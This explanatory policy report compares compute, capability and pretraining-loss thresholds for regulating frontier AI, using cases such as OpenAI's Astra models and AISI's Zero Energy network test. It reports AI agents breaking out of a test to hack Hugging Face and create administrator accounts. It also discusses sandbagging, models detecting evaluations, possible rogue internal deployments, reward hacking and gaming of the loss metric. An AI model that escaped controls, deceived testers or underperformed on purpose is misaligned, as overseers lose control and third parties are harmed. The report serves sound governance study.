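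The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created in an internal service. OpenAI's more serious defence would be that breaking out is not the same as deceiving anyone, which no court has settled. It could also argue that a hacking test naturally elicits hacking, but that argument is weak because OpenAI itself says it didn't intend the models to escape.

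If both models were below the 10^26 threshold, OpenAI had no duty to report the breach under SB 53. If either was above it, the duty depends on how a court would read the fourth definition. If the breach met that definition, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to report it, or until 4 August if the period began on 20 July. McCandlish's explanation is possible but incomplete, because a lower threshold would not by itself have made the breach reportable.

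SB 53 also allows the public to report potential critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California (2025). Hugging Face could have filed a report, but for several days it could not have told the state which company's model was responsible. A developer's duty to report matters because only OpenAI had the records linking the attack to its own test.

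### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July.

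Neither accusation depends on how many operations OpenAI used or whether it had released the model. The suit is consistent with McCandlish's view that SB 53 didn't cover the breach, but it is weak evidence for that view. The break-in itself does not violate SB 53, which penalises only failures to meet the duties it creates. A prosecutor who was sure that both models exceeded 10^26 operations could still prefer a nuisance claim, because it might force OpenAI to change how it tests models.

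Bonta also could not change the threshold himself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. General law can still reach a company that falls outside the compute threshold, but in this case it did so four months after the breach. Under general law, the state also gets no regular information about incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed.

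### Failures of the number and failures of the rest

| Law | Did it cover the models? | Was the breach reportable? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | GPT-5.6 Sol very probably; the prototype perhaps not | Yes, according to Herbosch | Release status, then the meaning of "serious incident" |
| SB 53 | Unknown | Doubtful even if it did | Training compute, then the meaning of "critical safety incident" |
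| Public nuisance and deception | These claims don't depend on the type of model | They create no duty to report | The company's conduct and statements |

A threshold failure occurs when a legal duty doesn't apply to a dangerous model because the model's compute is too low. A reporting gap occurs when the law covers the model but doesn't require its developer to report what happened. These problems need different remedies. Changing California's threshold and its definition of a reportable incident separately shows how much each matters. The wider definition used here is hypothetical and would include any serious case of a model breaking into another company's systems.

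| | Present definition of an incident | Wider definition |
|---|---|---|
| Line at 10^26 | Doubtful, and impossible if both models were below the line | Depends on the undisclosed compute |
| Line at 10^25 | Still doubtful | Almost certainly reportable |

Only a lower threshold and a wider definition together give a clear answer. The 10^25 threshold in AB 1 would very probably cover both models, but without a wider definition the state would still have to argue about deception. A wider definition alone would be enough if either model was above 10^26, but would not cover this breach if both were below it.

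The Governor of California proposes wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Testing during development would cover a prototype like OpenAI's before its developer decided whether to sell it. A week earlier, Ziosi and colleagues also concluded that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

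None of this would let an outsider check whether a model is above the threshold. After a radiation accident, an inspector can measure the source, but Hugging Face could not have worked out the intruder's training compute from the 17,000 events recorded on its servers. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the factors officials must consider in their annual review of the law's definitions, including whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The 10^26 threshold does badly on that factor here, since nearly five months after the breach the public still can't tell whether SB 53 applied to either model.

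## Capability thresholds set task by task

An outsider with access to a model can test whether it can break into a network, without knowing how many operations its developer used to train it. The largest AI companies base their own safety rules on such tests. These rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at dangerous tasks. A model that reaches one triggers safeguards or other duties.

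Like an ionization energy, a capability threshold depends on the target. A photon that ionizes a caesium atom may have too little energy to ionize a nitrogen molecule, and a model that can break into a poorly defended company network may fail against a well-defended one. The comparison is imperfect because a single photon either carries enough energy or doesn't, whereas a model may succeed in three attempts out of ten, and more often with better tools.

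### The developers' thresholds

Developers publish their thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry association, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company names abilities, typically in weapons of mass destruction, hacking and AI research, that would create an intolerable risk without safeguards.

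OpenAI calls its highest cyber level Critical, and a model can reach it in either of two ways. The first is to find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The second is to plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

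The table paraphrases one threshold per domain for three developers. The developers often revise the documents that set these thresholds, so the 2025 wordings may no longer be in force.

| Developer | Hacking | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or attacks hardened targets in new ways (Critical, 2026) | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat (High, 2025) | Gives every researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant (High, 2025) |
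| Anthropic | Under review, with no formal threshold (2025) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon (2025) | Doubles the pace of AI progress (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale (2025) | Helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale (2025) | Makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate (2025) |

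None of these entries mentions training compute, and only Anthropic's AI-research threshold contains a number. The others depend on words such as "many", "meaningful" and "severe". Two careful evaluators could therefore agree on every test result but disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Evaluators use several kinds of test to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The test that requires the least work is a comparison with an older model. If the older model was safe to release and the new one scores below it on every biology benchmark, the new one is probably safe to release too. A bottleneck test checks for one skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. A threat simulation covers most of an attack from start to finish. For a biological weapon, the Frontier Model Forum suggests giving novices a harmless version of the steps and comparing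 those who have the model's help with those who don't.

Such trials are expensive, and small ones are hard to interpret. Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has tripled, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time if the model had no effect.

### From test to safeguard

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary results for Astra, a model still in development, were too strong to rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release.

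Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The second requirement matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it, as happened in the July breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra played no part in that attack. The company increased its testing of Astra's safeguards and strengthened its security controls. Days later it gave vetted security specialists GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of an existing model, to help them prepare for attacks by autonomous AI.

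In mid-November OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and rated it Critical. Crossing the threshold changed the conditions of the model's release but did not prevent it. The public version has cyber safeguards that refuse or block dangerous requests.

OpenAI's decision in August worked like a legal presumption. The company treated the lack of proof that Astra was safe as enough reason to act, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous. The European Union applies a similar presumption at 10^25 operations, but OpenAI's was based on evidence about the hazard itself.

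### The Zero Energy results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested both Astra models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way in when the designers have not planted one. AISI's earlier networks all contained a deliberate weakness.

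*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI also ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol as a control.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
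| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs do not show that it always succeeds. Even so, a company would still be at serious risk if about three in four attacks succeeded.

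Besides applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own software. AISI had not seen this on its networks before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. No defenders were watching the network or trying to expel the intruder. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy so far but expects to test other companies' models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

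Models have still improved remarkably since spring. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Seven months later, another company's model succeeded in every attempt against a much harder network.

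Going from no successes to only successes looks like the crossing of a physical threshold, but finer tests show a more gradual change. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber abilities, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Flaws in real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
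| Flaws in real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Flaws in real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol already had many of the skills needed to attack Zero Energy. But the attack requires a long sequence of steps, and a model that lacks the skill for one of them can fail every time. If an attack has 20 steps and a model completes each with a probability of 80%, it finishes the whole attack about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 67% of the time. A moderate improvement in each skill can therefore suddenly make the whole attack much more likely to succeed.

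Zero Energy is strong evidence that the Astra models can attack hardened targets in new ways. The evidence that they can build exploits of every severity for many hardened systems is weaker, because Irregular's figures show that GPT-6 Astra solved none of the elite challenges. OpenAI's threshold requires only one of these abilities, so the Critical rating is still reasonable.

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, so it is risky to infer too much from a model's failure on one task.

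### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

AI research is dangerous less directly, because a model that speeds up the development of other models could leave companies and governments too little time to test them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for this, in effect since July 2026. The company crosses it when capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause of the speedup.

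Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's central estimate is that capabilities at Anthropic have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so the threshold of 2 is well inside it.

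The baseline is also uncertain. METR compared the past year with a period that began in March 2024. If AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, the baseline rate is too high and METR's estimate understates the acceleration. But Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been above the period's average, and a higher baseline would lower the ratio.

Cotra also works out how much faster people must be working for progress to double. She treats capability as the product of training compute and better methods. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast:

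(3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2.

She then assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments are equally important in finding new methods. With the same amount of compute, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine (3²) times as much labour. She estimates that the increase was four- to ninefold initially, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, and is perhaps tenfold now, because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

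These assumptions are rough, but they suggest that Anthropic's threshold gives a late warning. By the time overall progress has doubled, AI may already have changed the daily work of research by several times that much. Reaching the threshold also depends as much on the company as on the model, since a smaller laboratory with the same model and fewer chips for experiments might see much less acceleration.

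### Biology, persuasion and the role of compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 combined the two approaches in 2023 by setting a separate compute threshold for one kind of task. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

The order gave no derivation for the lower figure. The best argument for it is that specialised biological models need less compute, but Heim and Koessler's rough estimate of a hundredth would put the line at 10^24, ten times higher than Biden's. The difference mattered for xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that researchers in China had described a few months before the order. It had 100 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens, which gives

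6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23.

It was therefore six times over the order's line but below one at 10^24.

Even within biology, the choice of training data can matter more than the number of operations. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, about 20 times the order's threshold. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model predicted such sequences poorly. A smaller model trained on those genomes could be more dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

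The threshold also did not cover general-purpose chatbots with extensive knowledge of biology. These models are trained mainly on ordinary text, so the order applied its general threshold of 10^26 operations to them, even if they could guide a novice through laboratory work better than any sequence model.

Persuasion is a rare case where researchers have separated the effect of scale from that of later training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how far 19 models shifted the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain in conversations about 707 political issues. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 percentage points more opinion change. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%.

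The study also compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o released about seven months apart. The newer one moved opinions by about 3.5 points more. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase, the same gain from scale alone would take

10^(3.5 / 1.6) ≈ 150

times as much training compute. OpenAI has not described everything it changed between the versions, but an update to an existing model is very unlikely to have used that much. A compute threshold would probably have treated the two versions alike.

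### What changes the hazard after training

A model's abilities can also grow without further training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that developers increasingly add capability while a model is in use, and that laws based on training compute ignore this. One way is to use more inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce its answers. For example, a model can reason for longer before it answers, or try many times and keep the best attempt.

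Repeated attempts help most when software can recognise a success automatically. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in only 3% of its attempts and the attempts are independent. In a hundred attempts, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%.

An attacker can run each exploit and see whether it works. This kind of trial and error is much less useful for designing a pathogen, because someone would have to make and test each design in a laboratory. A given increase in inference compute can therefore raise the cyber hazard far more than the biological one.

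Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that compensates with inference compute. That reduction would move a model from ten times above the European threshold to ten times below it. The nearest parallel in radiation is multiphoton ionization by an intense laser. Physicists can calculate how its rate depends on the laser's intensity, but nobody has an equally reliable formula for the effect of inference compute on capability.

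Testers therefore need to specify how much inference compute a model may use. For The Last Ones, AISI plotted the steps each model completed against the number of tokens it had used, up to 100 million. When the institute estimated how fast cyber abilities are growing, it assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. At that limit, the length of cyber task that models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months by February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute's November 2025 estimate was eight months. A higher limit could change both the task length and how fast it grows.

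Tools can also make a model more capable without changing its training compute. Developers can place a model inside a program that lets it run commands, store notes and try again after a failure, which can turn a system with modest abilities in conversation into an effective agent.

Safeguards determine how much of a model's ability a user can reach. GPT-5.6-Cyber combines looser refusals with extra training in security. In an OpenAI test, it completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Penligent points out that these figures measure how many requests the model answered, not how many attacks succeeded. The extra training and the looser refusals both contribute to the difference, but the test does not show how much each contributes. The practical result for a malicious user would be much the same whatever the split, which is why OpenAI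 gives the model only to vetted defenders.

A company can withdraw access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose parameters anyone can download. Users can also remove the safeguards from such open-weight models by fine-tuning them. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability, and later tests found a smaller gap. Those comparisons did not include the most recent advances in closed models, so the gap may have widened again. If it has not, safeguards on a model like GPT-6.2 Astra give defenders less than a year before similar abilities become available to everyone.

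Ansari reviews 20 ways of governing models in use, including monitoring requests, verifying which model a company is running and blocking dangerous outputs. He finds that 15 of them rely on technology that a major provider already sells or operates. Identity checks on cloud customers are one example, though they are harder to apply to millions of small automated requests than to a few large training runs.

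He rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove any control built into the model, although controls on the surrounding platform may remain. The ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of them, agreed exactly on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

### The limits of capability testing

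Testers know that a model can do a dangerous task once it has done it, but a failure may be due to a poor prompt, weak tools, too little inference compute or a refusal. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum recommends varying the prompts, comparing several kinds of test and checking whether a low score reflects inability or refusal. These precautions reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, so a rule that applies safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out an ability is much safer than one that applies them only after the model has demonstrated it.

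Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

For some results, it hardly matters whether a model recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have broken into the Zero Energy network merely by realising that it was artificial. Recognition is a serious problem when a test finds no danger, because a model that behaves well or fails at a task during testing might act differently in use. Testers can make the conditions more realistic and watch how companies' own staff use the model, but no score alone can rule out danger.

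A benchmark also stops being informative once the best models can do nearly everything in it. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. By January 2026, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A threshold of 8, 20 or 40 hours would have been inside that interval.

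METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress is still exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

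This weakness matters for the AI-research thresholds because research involves choosing a question as well as writing code to answer it. A model could pass every coding test METR can devise and still choose experiments poorly. But Anthropic's threshold depends on the overall rate of progress, which can double even if people continue to choose the experiments.

Two reanalyses show how uncertain a fixed line on METR's scale would be. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to check whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

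The other analysis concerns the human times, which are often guesses or averages over a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in these times would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 100 hours could mean anything from about 43 to 230. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date when a model crosses a fixed threshold by about five months.

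Real work may be harder than any of these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares projected time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the projections are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. He reconstructed the projections from another index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the exact ratios mean little. Shorter horizons on real work are still plausible, because office work has unclear goals and missing information that benchmarks usually leave out. These horizons are measured at 80% reliability, however, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

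AI companies mostly assess their own models. They write the thresholds, choose many of the tests and decide what the results mean, even though a high rating can delay a product worth billions of dollars. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, but both groups work for the same company.

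Outside checks are becoming more common. AISI's results support a rating that OpenAI had already given its own model, a rating that went against the company's short-term commercial interest. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR depended on these companies for access, but according to its *Progress Report* (2026), it still concluded that agents inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing.

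These assessors still depend on permission. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of Anthropic's research. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings relied on the redacted material, so readers know that important evidence is missing but cannot evaluate it.

### Capability thresholds under the five conditions

Capability thresholds are tied to a mechanism of harm much more closely than compute thresholds are. A model that can attack a hardened network from a single instruction creates a distinct cause of harm by removing the need for a skilled human attacker. The AI-research thresholds are tied to harm less directly, because faster progress does not injure anyone by itself.

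*Ordering* holds only within a narrow task, and sometimes fails even there. Both models in Irregular's comparison solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so difficulty for people is an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI. Skills in different domains have no common scale. Radiation protection uses weighting factors to combine doses to different organs, but nobody has agreed how much skill at hacking equals a given skill in biology.

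A capability threshold remains stable as training becomes more efficient, because a model that can break into hardened networks is just as dangerous if its developer used a tenth of the usual compute. But if defenders use AI to repair their software, a network that counts as hardened in 2026 may look weak in 2028, and an attack that once justified a Critical rating may no longer work anywhere important.

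Zero Energy perfectly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models, but this result comes from one network and three models from one company. On Irregular's tests, the same abilities rose gradually, so a cutoff at 30% or 50% would be as arbitrary as one at 10^25 operations. Rapid progress makes this somewhat less of a problem, because a new model may pass from clearly below a threshold to clearly above it within a year.

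*Measurability* is the weakest point. Tests require a trained model, whereas training compute can be estimated beforehand, and failing a test is only weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. One advantage is that outsiders can test a model without its training records. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, but it needed a pre-release copy with the cyber safeguards switched off.

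## Proposed replacements: pretraining loss and developer spending

Late in 2026, two alternatives to training compute entered the American debate. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly an individual model predicts text before its later training. On 7 December, a California state senator introduced SB 27, which would select developers both by the compute behind their models and by a company-level measure, their spending on AI research.

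### Loss and perplexity

During pretraining, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score these predictions with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability p the model gave it | −ln p |
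|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average of the last column is about 2.77. This is the cross-entropy loss, and for N tokens the formula is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p.

Perplexity is e^L, here about 16, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a limit on perplexity is also a limit on loss. Better models have lower loss, so a developer crosses a loss limit by going below it.

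*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) begins its case for pretraining loss with a result from information theory that predicting data and compressing it are equivalent. Pachocki thinks new and surprising abilities come mainly from progress on compression, and that other techniques mostly make use of what pretraining has produced.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of the company's own code kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The difference looks small because the scale is logarithmic. A model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37% (e^−0.99) at a loss of 0.99, and 47% at 0.76.

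Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at pretraining losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%. He says he doesn't know what these abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects current auditing methods to become less effective and models to become more aware of being tested.

He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would commit to staying on the safe side of a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. OpenAI staff told critics that this was not yet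 a specific proposal, and the essay names no one to judge whether a developer has complied.

Loss has one clear advantage over training compute. If a developer learns to build the same model with a tenth of the operations, the model can drop below a compute threshold, but its loss stays the same. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point and adds that more efficient use of compute seems to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

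### The break in OpenAI's curve

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so the developers' first limit could apply almost as soon as they agreed on it.

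The steep line covers only about nine months and a few models, and METR left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. METR also found no such break in two broad indices of capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the gap between perplexity and capability measures. The loss test involves no long answers, so it would miss changes in that skill. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

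*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, the new rate will probably not last, though the models really did improve.

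The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Recent models train on more code, so they might have improved at predicting code in particular. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, and it changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but does not rule it out.

There is some evidence against Ord's worry about code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three scores were strongly correlated, and using one instead of another hardly changed the results. However, Ivanov did not have access to OpenAI's models, which could differ.

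### Objections to a limit on loss

Pachocki names four difficulties with his own idea. Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, a score does not correspond to any test that developers can act on, loss omits advances made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that developers could manipulate the measure and would keep accumulating better methods while the limit was in place, but they still support the proposal. They work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants it to slow down.

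The omission of later training matters most. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki with his own company's loss curve and a comparison of several OpenAI models. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
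|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller effect, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, not the most.

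Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, since developers could add limits on later training. But they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could then help build smarter ones despite the limit.

How much would a loss limit slow progress, then? Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple equation predicted each model's score on the public Epoch index from its loss and its release date, and accounted for 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models. The ratio is

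6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%,

with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. A limit on loss would therefore at most halve the rate of progress, if the pattern also held for closed models. A 20-point improvement would take about 2.9 years instead of 1.5.

Ivanov doubts that the pattern would hold if developers had no other way to improve their models. Kaplan's most serious objection is that in that case, with pretraining capped, companies would put more money and effort into reinforcement learning, which, according to The Rupture Brief, he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model can learn to earn the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Larsen and colleagues think the benefits of any agreed standard probably outweigh this kind of shift. Their judgement concerns both politics and training, and no experiment has tested it.

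Manipulation is a more practical problem. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, however capable the model is. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones would work too. Suppose a developer trains a model to place 10% of its probability on meaningless tokens that never occur in the test, and to reduce the rest in proportion. Every correct token now gets 0.9 times its former probability, and the loss rises by

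−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

A model with a true loss of 0.68 would have a reported loss of about 0.785, well outside the range that worries Pachocki. The developer could delete the meaningless tokens before using the model without losing anything. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan likewise objects that the design of the training run and the format of the test can change the number.

Auditors could counter this by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training a model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch blatant cheating, but some cases would be hard to judge. For example, a developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would change its score on a test of single-token prediction. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most other plausible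 measures, unless a developer sabotages a model's score on a particular dataset.

Comparing laboratories is difficult because each measures loss on its own code and with its own tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 600-character passage equally well, with a total −ln p of 117 each, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180:

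| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 130 | 180 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Loss per character | 0.195 | 0.195 |

A limit of 0.70 would put model B past it and leave model A far from it, although both predict the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character removes the difference. Ivanov made a similar adjustment, so the tokenization problem seems solvable.

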